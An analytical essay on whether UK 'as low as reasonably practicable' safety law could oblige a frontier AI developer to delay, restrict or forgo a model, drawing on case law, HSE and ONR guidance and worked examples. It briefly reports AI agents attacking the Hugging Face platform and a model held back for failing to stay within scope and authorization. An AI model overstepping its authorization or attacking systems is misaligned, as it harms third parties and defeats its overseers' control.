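# Is Not Training or Not Releasing a Frontier AI Model a Reasonably Practicable Safeguard?

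## The question and the two legal ideas behind it

A company that has trained a frontier AI model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, may find that its safeguards are incomplete. It can release the model anyway, wait until the safeguards are ready, restrict the model to selected users, or drop it. UK safety law has an old standard for choosing among safety measures. Whoever creates a risk must reduce it to a level that is as low as reasonably practicable, which safety engineers abbreviate to ALARP. It is unclear whether that standard could ever require a company to hold a model back. Holding a model back may be a safety measure like any other, or it may belong to an earlier decision about whether the activity is justified at all.

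Between August and October 2026, OpenAI did some version of all four. It first slowed work on its Astra model, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It then prepared to release Astra broadly while keeping the strongest hacking functions from most users, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In late September it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". By late October it had released GPT-6.1 Terra to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI places Terra at the higher of its two levels of cyber risk and gave it the protections built for Astra.

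Dropping a model can, in effect, just delay the product. OpenAI never put GPT-6.1 Astra on sale, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### Two readings of the duty

OpenAI made these choices under its own rules. Suppose instead that an ALARP duty had governed GPT-6.1 Astra.

On the safeguard reading, holding the model back is one more measure alongside monitoring, access controls and further training. It removes more risk than the others and costs more, but the same test applies, so the company must do it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Safety engineering gives this reading some support. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply UK safety engineering to frontier AI and put eliminating a hazard ahead of reducing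 its risk. Not having the model is the surest way to eliminate its hazard. They do not draw that conclusion, and their worked examples concern safer training and guardrails for a model that the developer means to deploy.

On the prior-question reading, ALARP governs only how carefully a company carries out an activity. Before the ALARP weighing begins, someone must decide, under a separate test, whether the company should carry out the activity at all. Radiation protection separates these two questions in this way.

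### What "reasonably practicable" means

The Court of Appeal gave the phrase "reasonably practicable" its meaning in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, when it had to decide whether securing the roof and sides of a road inside a mine was reasonably practicable. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case note from the legal-advice charity CASCAIDr, the Coal Mines Act 1911 put an absolute duty on the mine owner to secure every such road, and the owner could escape civil liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to do so.

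Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". If the sacrifice is so grossly disproportionate that the risk is insignificant beside it, the owner has met the burden of proof. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

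The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, bases its guidance to inspectors on these passages. Statutes mostly use the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), and HSE applies the same test to both phrases. HSE defines the duty-holder as the person or organisation that creates the risk and is legally responsible for controlling it.

Sacrifice means the duty-holder's own cost. HSE counts the expense of installing, running and maintaining a measure, the productivity the duty-holder loses as a direct result, and any temporary shutdown during the work. It subtracts any benefits the measure brings to the duty-holder. Neither a particular firm's ability to pay nor a particular project's financial viability matters, so a start-up and a large company face the same test. HSE's example of lost productivity is a new guard that makes a machine less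 efficient, which is very different from losing the income from a product that is never released.

Gross disproportion separates ALARP from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a firm adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains, the duty-holder is presumed to adopt the measure unless it can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth in money terms. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is plainly grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is plainly not. HSE gives no formula for the cases in between, though it believes that the greater the risk, the further costs should be allowed to exceed benefits.

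HSE's inspectors rarely do this weighing from scratch. They compare what a duty-holder does with recognised good practice, which HSE settles in discussion with employers, unions and others. A new technology may lack established good practice, as frontier AI seems to. The duty-holder then follows whatever good practice does apply and works out the rest from first principles. HSE also warns its staff not to assume that a high standard is reasonably practicable because a few employers have adopted it. So OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra would not by itself oblige a competitor to do the same.

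### Tolerability, and the separate test of justification

HSE places the weighing inside a larger scheme, the tolerability of risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, traces the scheme to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. HSE developed it further in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Risks in the top region are unacceptable, those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if the duty-holder has reduced them ALARP. The limits can differ between industries, because HSE accepts in the nuclear document that people find the hazards of some industries easier to tolerate than those of others.

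The top region complicates the choice between the readings. There a duty-holder cannot use cost to justify the risk, so the activity has to change or end, whether or not stopping counts as a "measure". HSE's short guide notes that nobody can eliminate the risk from an activity entirely "unless the activity is stopped", and it connects this point to tolerability, not to the list of measures a duty-holder must consider. This is weak evidence for the prior-question reading, because it is one sentence in a guide for new staff.

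In radiation protection, justification is the test of whether a practice does more good than harm and so may begin. A practice is a kind of activity that adds radiation exposure, such as generating power with a given reactor design. The chapter *System of radiation protection* in the 2013 Euratom directive requires those who decide to introduce a practice to intend that its benefit to individuals or society outweigh the harm to health it may cause. It treats keeping doses low as a separate principle.

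This test differs from the upper limit of tolerability, which concerns only the size of the risk. A practice with a small risk and no benefit would fall within the limit but would not be justified.

Justification and ALARP can also lead to different decisions about the same model, so the choice between them can decide the case. A model might do patients a great deal of good but earn its developer very little. If holding back is treated as an ALARP measure, the developer has almost no sacrifice of its own to weigh against the risk, and it is unclear how the patients' loss would count. Under justification, their loss is the main argument for going ahead. With a lucrative model of little use to anyone else, the developer's large sacrifice weighs against holding back under ALARP, but the small social benefit gives little reason to go ahead under justification.

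### Where in a model's life a developer can stop

A decision not to proceed can fall at any of five stages.

| Stage | What the developer does | What not proceeding means |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chooses the design, data and scale of the training run | Never starting the run |
| Training | Runs the training process | Pausing or ending the run |
| Testing | Measures capabilities and tries out safeguards | Shelving the model or sending it back for more training |
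| Internal deployment | Lets its own staff use the model for practical work | Keeping the model from staff |
| Release | Offers the model to outside users | Withholding the model or limiting who may use it |

Forgoing a model means deciding never to train or release it. Delaying means postponing either step until a stated condition is met. Withholding release means keeping the trained model from outsiders, though the developer may still use it internally. Restricted access means that only selected users can use the model or its most dangerous capabilities.

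Developers already have gates at several of these points. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review between research and internal deployment and another before external deployment. OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It paused some larger reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, for longer, and restarted one large run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published a month later, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's rules for models at the Critical level call for it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whether or not it plans to release the model.

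*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a regulator approve the riskiest models twice, before development and before deployment. Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism, that much of the existing work on AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe) concerns the decision to deploy. They point out that in aerospace, an engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it passed the tests at the end.

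The timing also changes the ALARP weighing. HSE tells its inspectors to measure risk and sacrifice from the present situation. A developer that gives up a model before training loses the expected income but saves the cost of the training run. Once it has spent that money, giving up the model saves much less. If lost income counts as sacrifice at all, giving up the model becomes a larger sacrifice as the project advances, so it is hardest to require under a standard that applies only at release.

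### Whether the duty reaches AI developers

In most places no ALARP duty applies to AI developers as such. Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI lacks the established regulations and standards that engineers in other fields use to derive safety requirements. Britain is a partial exception, though its extent is unsettled.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applies whatever the technology. Section 6 places duties on those who design, make, import or supply articles for use at work, and a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* states that this covers artificial intelligence and machine learning software. The supplier must devise and carry out whatever tests are necessary. A developer selling a model to British employers might therefore already owe a duty. But the question concerned software that controls machinery,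 designs workplace articles or supports decisions affecting safety at work. It was also addressed to "Her Majesty's Government", so it predates September 2022 and therefore ChatGPT. The ministerial answer does not bind a court, and it does not settle whether a general-purpose model offered over the internet to anyone is an article for use at work.

Section 3 of the Act looks more promising for risks to the public. It requires employers to conduct their business so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, they do not expose people outside their employment to risks to health or safety. The Court of Appeal held in 1993, in a case against the trustees of the Science Museum, that "risk" here means the possibility of danger, so a prosecutor need not wait for an injury. A developer working in Britain could therefore fall within the section. Training abroad raises the question of whether the Act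 applies outside Britain. The Act also protects health and safety rather than money or data, so it fits a model that helps a criminal shut down a hospital's equipment better than one that helps him empty bank accounts.

HSE describes its work on AI as mainly covering AI used in workplaces and the supply of workplace products, with a looser third category for AI that affects its role "to protect people and places". It plans new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety regulation applies to AI. Even where a duty exists, enforcing it against individuals may be difficult. A health and safety lawyer quoted in Highways Magazine called the Act's provision on directors' liability "hard to prosecute".

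Choosing between the readings is therefore mostly a choice about how to design a standard. Company rules are a weak substitute for a standard because the company can rewrite them. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it rolled back that promise in February 2026, Axios reported. The existing rules also lack an agreed measure of acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which trigger particular safeguards, and increasingly on marginal risk, which is how much a model changes the risk compared with a chosen baseline.

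Several writers would put ALARP in that gap. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) recommends it as a "third way" between the European Commission's draft duty to reduce risks "as far as possible" and the Parliament's "as far as technically feasible". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a system used in many industries, in which risk above the higher of two thresholds is unacceptable and an ALARP duty applies between them. It suggests that crossing a threshold could oblige an AI company to notify a regulator with the power to veto its decision. A veto would cover models above the higher threshold, but for a model below it, whoever drafts the standard still has to decide whether "do not release" is among the measures the developer must weigh.

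## What the ALARP weighing yields when the measure is not to act

One way to decide whether "do not release" belongs among the measures is to weigh it like any other measure and look at the result. An ordinary measure, such as a guard on a machine, costs the duty-holder some money and removes some of the risk. Not acting removes all the risk the activity creates, but the duty-holder gives up everything it would have gained.

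Let S be the duty-holder's sacrifice in pounds and R the value in pounds of the risk that the measure removes. Let D be the disproportion factor, the number by which sacrifice may exceed the value of the risk before the excess counts as gross. The duty-holder may reject the measure only if

S / R > D

When the measure is to stop, S is the profit from the activity and R is the whole of its risk. So the duty-holder must stop unless the activity's profit is more than D times the value of its risk. If D is 10, an activity whose risk is valued at £20 million a year must make more than £200 million a year in profit to continue.

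The rule assumes that lost profit counts as sacrifice. Britain's nuclear safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), accepts that it can. Its October 2025 guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, allows the sacrifice to include profit that a power station loses during an outage. That example involves a temporary shutdown, not a station that closes for good or never opens. However, ONR also counts "any costs borne by the dutyholder" in carrying out the measure, and that wording does not require the loss to be temporary.

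ONR counts only the extra loss that the measure causes. If a station was going to shut for maintenance anyway, the operator cannot count the whole shutdown as a loss caused by a safety measure fitted at the same time. Similarly, a developer that shelves a new model usually keeps selling the old one, so it loses only the difference in profit between the two. That may be far less than the revenue it had forecast for the new model.

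### Where the factor comes from

The factor has little legal basis. ONR acknowledges that no definitive legal guidance exists on how much disproportion is gross. The numbers it reports come from John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, who suggested them at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public, and around ten for higher risks to the public. A court could choose other numbers. HSE knows of no authoritative case law behind its own view that the factor should rise with the risk.

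The gross disproportion test may not last. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes *Baker v Quantum*, a 2011 judgment of the UK's highest court that calls gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), an independent taskforce's report to the Prime Minister, recommends replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate" given the level of risk. Nail expects the change to matter well beyond the nuclear industry. The government supported all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026). In a letter sent that month, *Implementing the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce Review* (2026), HM Treasury promises to carry out the government's measures by December 2027.

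### Two cases

Two hypothetical companies show how the rule works with a factor of 10. The amounts are in millions of pounds a year.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 100 | 300 |
| Benefits to other people | 50 | 50 |
| Risk to health and safety | 20 | 20 |
| Other harms | 0 | 400 |
| Profit divided by risk | 5 | 15 |
| Result under ALARP | Stop | Continue |
| All benefits minus all harms | +130 | −70 |

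Company A earns five times the value of the risk it creates. Because that is less than ten times, it must stop, even though its activity does £130 million more good than harm.

The bias towards safety alone produces this result. Company A's profit exceeds the risk by £80 million even without the benefits to other people, and including them would raise the ratio only to 7.5. With a factor of three, the most that Locke suggested for workers, company A could continue. So the same activity may be lawful if the company's employees bear the risk and unlawful if its neighbours do.

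HSE biases the weighing towards safety because estimates of risk are imprecise, and the extra weight partly compensates for errors that could kill people. The bias is fairly cheap when the measure is a machine guard, because at worst the company spends several times what the guard is worth. When the measure is to stop, the bias can cost the entire value of the activity. Company A and its customers give up £150 million of benefits so that other people avoid £20 million of expected harm.

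### Whose benefits count

The result also depends on who receives the benefits. Suppose company A cuts its prices so that £85 million of its profit goes to its customers instead. The total benefit is still £150 million and the risk is still £20 million, but the company's own profit falls to £15 million. That is less than the value of the risk, so the company would have to stop even with a factor of one. If the taskforce's word "proportionate" came to mean a factor near one, the reform would let company A continue at its old prices but not at its new ones.

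Nuclear guidance excludes other people's losses from the weighing. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), written with the nuclear industry and its regulators, confines ALARP compliance to the risk and sacrifice of the duty-holder's own business. ONR gives the example of two neighbouring sites with different owners. If a measure at the first site creates work for the second, the first owner cannot count the second's costs as a reason to reject the measure. By the same logic, company A cannot count what its customers would lose, so charging them less weakens its defence.

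Under British law, operators that discharge radioactive waste must use the "best available techniques", and according to the UK government, wider social and economic factors can count in judging whether they comply. Under ALARP, such factors can count only later, when the regulator decides how to respond to a breach. ONR may then consider the wider public interest, but it believes it has no authority to weigh national concerns such as "keeping the lights on". A regulator might therefore decline to act against a very useful activity, but the company would still be breaking the law.

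Public benefits might enter the weighing itself in one way, because HSE recognises that a safety measure can transfer risk to other people. A fan that clears fumes from a workshop may blow them towards the neighbours, and HSE subtracts the neighbours' added risk from the fan's benefit. If the new risk comes from a different hazard, and would exceed the risk the measure prevents even when properly controlled, the duty-holder should not adopt the measure. A developer could argue that withholding a model that finds flaws in hospital software leaves patients in greater danger. This argument is doubtful, because in HSE's examples the measure creates the new danger, while the hospital's flaws already existed. At most, it would bring in benefits to health and safety, and not others such as cheaper software or better schooling.

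### Which harms count

Company B, by contrast, may continue even though its activity does £70 million more harm than good, because it earns fifteen times the value of the safety risk. The calculation leaves out the other £400 million of harm, which might be money that criminals steal with the company's product, because the 1974 Act protects health and safety rather than money. The bias towards safety gives little protection because it multiplies only the £20 million safety risk. Stopping company B would take a factor of at least 15, which is more than Locke suggested for any risk.

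How a harm is classified can decide the case. When an accident has effects beyond the site, ONR usually counts clean-up costs and other social and economic harm on the risk side. If £10 million of company B's other harms resulted from the same accidents that injure people, the risk would be £30 million, the ratio would fall to exactly ten, and the company would have to stop. If a model helped a criminal attack a hospital, the hospital's financial losses might also count on the risk side, alongside the injuries to patients.

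### The choice of baseline

The weighing also needs a starting point, which for an existing activity is the present situation. For an installation under construction, HSE accepts that nobody can separate the cost of the safety measures from the cost of building, so it starts from an option it already knows to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice. Inspectors then ask whether the duty-holder should go further.

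The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Suppose company A could buy a safeguard that costs £10 million a year and removes £18 million of its £20 million risk. Compared with the present situation, stopping still costs £100 million and removes £20 million of risk, so the ratio of cost to risk removed is still five. HSE wants the duty-holder to adopt the option with the lowest remaining risk unless its cost is grossly disproportionate, and no option leaves less risk than stopping. Company A would therefore have to close, even though the safeguard would remove nine-tenths of the risk at a tenth of the cost.

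Suppose instead that the weighing starts from the company with the safeguard in place, as HSE would do for a new plant. The company earns £90 million, and stopping would remove only the remaining £2 million of risk. The ratio of earnings lost to risk removed is 45, so the company fits the safeguard and carries on.

The second result is far more sensible, and it is hard to believe that HSE intended the first. Elsewhere, HSE's guidelines protect a design that a business needs to achieve its "very essence". But the first result does follow from HSE's instructions for existing activities if stopping counts as a measure. Anyone who includes "do not release" in an AI standard would need to specify that the developer should compare it with releasing the model under the best practicable safeguards.

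The present situation is not a useful baseline for a model that does not exist yet. Not building the model leaves everything as it is, so there is no reduction in risk to weigh against a cost. HSE's other baseline avoids this problem by assuming that something will be built, so it can help decide how safe the model should be but not whether to build it.

A developer may also struggle to find a known, practicable option to start from. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, which deals with design, expects a new facility to be no riskier than the best existing practice "for comparable functions". A chemical company can usually point to an existing plant that makes the same product, but a frontier AI developer is often trying to build something that no existing model can match. It could start from its previous model, but that comparison would ignore the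 new capabilities that are the reason for building the next one.

### Elimination and avoidance as controls

Despite these difficulties, there is a good case for including "do not act" among the measures. HSE's design guidance puts eliminating a hazard at the top of its hierarchy of controls. It recommends that the duty-holder start with the safest practicable design and move to the next safest only after showing that the first is not reasonably practicable. If not acting counts as a measure, it will nearly always come first, and a developer would have to explain why it should release anything.

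ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, goes further and lists deciding not to start or continue the activity that creates a risk as one way of treating it. Some safety regulators draw on the standard. In 2014, Australia's rail safety regulator added references to ISO 31000 to the guideline now published as ONRSR's *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021). That guideline covers a duty in the same words as the British one. British case law also leaves room for avoidance, since Lord Justice Tucker spoke in *Edwards* of weighing the risk against the measures necessary to "eliminate" it.

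ALARP can also already end an activity that nobody has ordered a company to stop. Suppose that the only way for company A to remove its £20 million risk and keep operating is a safety system costing £150 million a year. The cost is 7.5 times the risk, so with a factor of 10 the company must install the system. HSE ignores whether a project remains financially viable, so the company cannot object that the system costs more than its entire profit. It would rather close and lose £100 million. If the duty can force a company to spend £150 million to remove a risk, it seems strange that it could never require the company to give up £100 million to remove the same risk.

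The argument is weaker for AI because no developer can buy a safeguard that removes all the risk at a known price. The other evidence is also weaker than it first appears. ONR's example of eliminating a hazard is replacing a flammable hydraulic fluid with one that does not burn, which removes the fire risk and leaves the machine running. HSE's design guidance compares designs and processes, including "different means of producing an end product", but does not mention producing nothing. ISO 31000 covers every kind of risk an organisation faces, including commercial ones, and does not interpret the 1974 Act.

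When ONR does expect an operator to shut a plant, it bases this on whether the risk is tolerable. In its advice on ageing facilities, it expects the operator to stop if ONR judges the risk intolerable, unless there is no safer alternative. ONR treats tolerability as separate from the ALARP duty. An operator can reduce a risk as low as reasonably practicable and still be left with an unacceptable one.

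Whether shelving a model counts as not acting depends on how broadly one defines the activity. If the activity is the business of providing AI, a developer that shelves one model and keeps selling another has made what looks like an ordinary substitution, which ALARP can easily handle. It resembles replacing a machine's hydraulic fluid and continuing to run the machine. If the activity is releasing this particular model, shelving it means not acting at all.

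### ALARP in writing on AI safety

Papers that apply ALARP to AI mostly treat non-use as a substitution or place the decision to stop outside ALARP. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, by Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at HSE, takes the first approach. It considers whether an engineering firm should use a machine-learning model to find defects in X-ray images of welds.

They trained an image classifier, tested it on 246 images and compared three ways of inspecting welds. A human inspector could check every weld at £350 an image, the classifier could do all the work, or the classifier could check every image first and send suspected cracks and other serious defects to the inspector. For simplicity, they assumed that the inspector never makes a mistake, which is the hardest standard for a model to beat. If every defect was a crack, the mixed approach had the lowest expected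 cost only when more than 87.2% of the welds had no defect. If every defect was porosity (small gas pockets), the threshold was 82.4%.

Here, not using the model is one of the options, and it can be the best choice if enough welds are defective. But the firm inspects its welds whether or not it uses the model. Di Francesco and colleagues also define ALARP without the word "gross", and they count the model's benefits as negative risk before choosing the option with the lowest total. That is closer to a test of net benefit than to the weighing in *Edwards*. It works well for a customer choosing between a model and an inspector, but a developer deciding whether to release a general-purpose model has no comparable substitute for it.

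In 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* separated stopping from ALARP more sharply. It described pausing as one fast response that a capability threshold could trigger, and a clear "no-go" as one possible consequence of crossing a risk threshold. It reserved ALARP for risks below the highest threshold. The paper also distinguished two trade-offs that the formula combines. Society first weighs a technology's harms against its benefits, and may set a less strict threshold if the benefits are greater. The cost of safety measures is considered separately, and ALARP is one way to do that. Under this scheme, company A's benefits to other people would help determine the threshold instead of being left out of the calculation.

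Feakins and colleagues also do not include non-deployment in their list of measures. The list covers changes to how a company develops or deploys a model, and steps that limit the severity of harm, such as restricting who can use it. Their closest suggestion to not acting is that managers consider the dangers of a new type of model before developing it, for example one that performs better but whose reasoning is harder for people to follow.

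If a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm appears to be infinite. They also suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because a developer may still deploy if reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate. The formula does not support this, because if R is infinite, S divided by R is zero for any finite sacrifice. No sacrifice can then be grossly disproportionate, so the developer must stop once stopping counts as a measure.

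A finite value for the harm avoids that result but makes the answer depend heavily on the probability. Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, and assume a round value of £2 million for each life. The expected harm is then £16 billion, and with a factor of 10 the developer may release the model only if it expects to earn more than £160 billion from it. If the chance is one in a billion, the threshold falls to £160 million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that estimates of such risks rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement, because there is little data from past incidents. HSE's bias towards safety is supposed to allow for imprecise estimates, but a factor of 10 cannot make up for an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

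## Whether safety law takes the hazardous activity as given

Treating stopping like any other measure in the ALARP weighing gives odd results. Regulators would avoid this problem if they took the business as given and looked only at how safely the company runs it. British and Australian guidance contains passages that support this approach and others that support counting stopping as a measure. Courts have occasionally considered whether a careful person would have stopped altogether.

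### The essence of a business

The best evidence that safety law takes the activity as given comes from HSE's guidelines for its inspectors. Some companies must send HSE a safety case or plan at the design stage. If the design does not reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable, HSE may reject the safety case, ask for a different design or use its enforcement powers to prevent further work. But HSE accepts that it could not reject a design, and so stop the undertaking, if the company could not achieve the "very essence or ethos of the business" without that design. The inspector would then consider only how to reduce the design's risks.

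HSE adds that such situations will be rare, because most businesses can achieve their essence in several ways. A company with several possible designs can switch to a safer one and carry on, so its business survives in the common case as well as the rare one. Similarly, for smaller choices, HSE may have to accept a process with intrinsically more dangerous components if no other process will provide the products the company exists to make.

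The passage is weak legal authority. HSE qualifies it with "depending on the particular legal context", cites no case for it and leaves the final decision on compliance to the courts. The guidelines are also old, published in 2001 with minor updates in 2003. By June 2025 HSE was reviewing them and directing readers to the National Archives for the historical version. HSE is moving its tolerability framework onto new web pages and says it does not intend to change the framework's principles. It does not say the same about the guidelines for inspectors, so the passage may not survive the review.

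### Companies that cannot afford the safeguards

HSE's refusal to consider a company's finances suggests that safety law does not always take the hazardous activity as given, because a company that cannot pay for a required safeguard may have to stop. The Court of Appeal explained the principle in *R v Howe*, a leading case on sentencing for safety offences. Elliott and Appleby, a barrister and a solicitor, quote the court's reasoning that a small company's employees would face more danger than a large company's if finances were considered.

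ONRSR, Australia's rail safety regulator, says that an operator that cannot afford a reasonably practicable control should not engage in the activity that creates the risk. Safe Work Australia, a national policy body, gives the same advice to businesses in general in *How to determine what is reasonably practicable* (2013).

So the law does not guarantee that any particular company will survive. Suppose that protecting a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from thieves costs £50 million a year, and that this cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk. A start-up with £20 million could not lawfully train the model, but a large developer that paid for the protection could.

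The start-up would have to give up its model because it could not afford a safeguard. Nobody would have weighed "do not train" as a safeguard in its own right, and the large developer would go on training. The rule about money gives the safeguard reading only modest support, because it limits who may carry out a hazardous activity without settling whether anyone should.

The rule is also not absolute. ONR accepts that an operator's means can sometimes count as part of the "time" or "trouble" of a measure, for example when the operator must decide which of several improvements to make first. Elliott and Appleby would exempt public bodies altogether because Parliament sets their budgets and, they argue, safety law should not demand spending that conflicts with Parliament's wishes. However, ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) says that an ALARP case should not normally include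 arguments that a fixed government budget has other priorities. The disagreement would matter if a government laboratory wanted to train a frontier model.

### Stopping as an option in Australian guidance

Australian law gives more scope for requiring a duty-holder to stop the activity. Its rail safety law and its model workplace safety law both require a duty-holder to eliminate risks so far as is reasonably practicable. The duty-holder may minimise a risk instead only if eliminating it is not reasonably practicable.

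ONRSR illustrates the rail duty with a fictional company, ABC Rail, which runs an overnight freight service. Its staff sometimes have to calculate the weight of a load by hand, and an unbalanced load could derail a train and kill the crew. ABC Rail considers ending freight loading, which would eliminate the risk, but rejects this as unrealistic because loading is integral to its core business. It then compares fitting scales to its existing equipment with buying an automated loading system, and buys the automated system, which costs more but makes loading much safer and more efficient.

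ABC Rail rejects stopping before it looks at any costs, so it doesn't estimate the profit it would lose or claim that the loss would be grossly disproportionate. In this example, the company has to consider stopping but does not have to weigh the cost against the reduction in risk.

Australian rail operators must record their reasons for rejecting each control they consider. Under the same rule, an AI developer would have to explain in writing why it had not shelved its model. If ABC Rail's explanation is good enough, though, the developer could just write that AI is its core business.

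Safe Work Australia's guide supports the safeguard reading much more clearly than anything in HSE's guidelines. According to Safe Work Australia, it may be reasonable to require a company to eliminate the risk by "ceasing the relevant activity" if the possible harm is serious enough and a significant risk of serious injury or illness remains after the company has considered all the "affordable" controls. Stopping is the last step in the same duty, and the guide makes no exception for a company's core business.

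It is less clear how the guide would apply to a frontier model. The guide's example of serious harm is a case where death or serious injury is at least moderately likely. That fits a builder who sends workers onto a fragile roof every day, but not a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a great many people. A court might still decide that harm on that scale was serious enough. The guide also interprets Australian legislation, so a British court would not have to follow it.

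### When the risk is unacceptable

British nuclear regulation can treat an intolerable risk as a reason to stop an activity, separately from the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The Office for Nuclear Regulation treats ALARP as a legal duty and tolerability as its own policy, and acknowledges that no legal duty requires a risk to be tolerable. If every remaining improvement at an old plant would cost 100 times the value of the risk it removes, the operator has met its ALARP duty, but people living nearby may still be in too much danger.

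ONR marks the start of the unacceptable region with numerical limits called Basic Safety Levels. A few are legal limits on radiation doses, and the rest are guidance for inspectors. If a plant exceeds one, ONR considers shutting it down or curtailing its work. ONR lets the plant continue only if the operator has a plan to reduce the risk later and can show that no further reduction is reasonably practicable in the short term.

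This condition suggests that ONR does not count shutting down as one of the operator's reasonably practicable options. If it did, most operators could continue only by showing that closure was grossly disproportionate, because closing would reduce the risk immediately. ONR seems instead to treat shutdown as a regulator's response to an intolerable risk, which fits the prior-question reading.

ONR makes an exception for facilities that would remain dangerous even if work stopped, such as a store of very hazardous material. ONR is stricter about new facilities, which it expects to meet at least the Basic Safety Levels. An untrained model resembles a new facility more than an existing store, because a developer can avoid its risks by not training it.

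ONR defines tolerability as society's willingness to live with a risk in order to secure certain benefits. Whoever sets a limit for frontier AI could therefore consider what patients or students would gain from it.

This system would be difficult to copy for AI. Nuclear operators need a site licence, and ONR can use the licence conditions to control what they do, but AI developers in Britain hold no such licence.

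Another problem is that a numerical risk limit might work for accidents but would be much harder to apply to misuse. ONR does not apply its risk framework to nuclear security, because an "intelligent adversary" plans deliberately and numerical estimates are poorly suited to such threats. Instead, it makes qualitative judgements about the current threat, the attractiveness of the target and the possible consequences. Many of the harms that people fear from frontier models also involve an adversary, such as a criminal who attacks a hospital.

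### Two negligence cases about stopping

In two negligence cases in the early 1950s, the House of Lords considered a claimant's argument that the defendant should not have carried on with the activity. Negligence depends on what a reasonably careful person would have done, so these cases do not interpret the ALARP duty, but they do show how judges reasoned about stopping.

In *Latimer v AEC* (1953), a storm had flooded a factory that employed about 4,000 people. The water mixed with an oily coolant and left a slippery film on the floor. The company set 40 men to clean up and used all its sawdust, about three tons, but could not cover the whole floor. Latimer slipped while moving a heavy barrel on the night shift, and it crushed his ankle. The trial judge found the company negligent for not closing the factory, or at least the dangerous part of it, but the Court of Appeal and the House of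 Lords disagreed.

Lord Tucker accepted that a careful employer might have to close a factory if the danger was "sufficiently grave". He saw no evidence that the danger had been that serious, since nobody else had slipped or complained. Lord Porter pointed out that Latimer's side had not included closure in its written claim and nobody had explored it in evidence, so the judges could not tell whether a partial closure would have been possible or how much work it would have held up. Lord Oaksey agreed with the result with some doubt, and thought a jury could properly have found the company negligent on the same facts.

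Under the 1974 Act, the same lack of evidence could hurt the company instead. Elliott and Appleby explain that once the prosecution has shown that a company exposed people to a risk, the company must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. If closing counts as a measure, a company that never looked into it would struggle to prove that closing was not reasonably practicable. An AI developer in that position would need evidence about the cost of shelving its model, even if it had never seriously considered it.

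The House of Lords' decision in *Bolton v Stone* (1951), two years before *Latimer*, raised the possibility of ending an activity permanently. A batsman at the Cheetham Cricket Club had hit a ball out of the ground and injured a woman in the road. Only five or six balls had reached the road in 28 years, according to The Daily Star's *Cricket in the Dock*, and the judges did not find the club negligent. Lord Reid considered the case borderline and thought that if the risk had been substantial, nobody should have played cricket on that ground at all.

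On this account of his view, the size of the risk decides the matter, and the members' loss of their ground does not count. That is closer to an upper limit of tolerability than to the ALARP weighing. Lord Oaksey was more relaxed about small risks. He said that people can avoid some unlikely dangers only by isolating themselves almost completely, and that an ordinarily careful person does not go that far.

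Both cases concerned a limited stoppage. Latimer's employer would have closed for a night, and the cricketers could have looked for another ground. The nearest equivalents for a developer are delaying a release and shelving one model. Neither case suggests that a company might have to give up manufacturing or a club might have to give up cricket.

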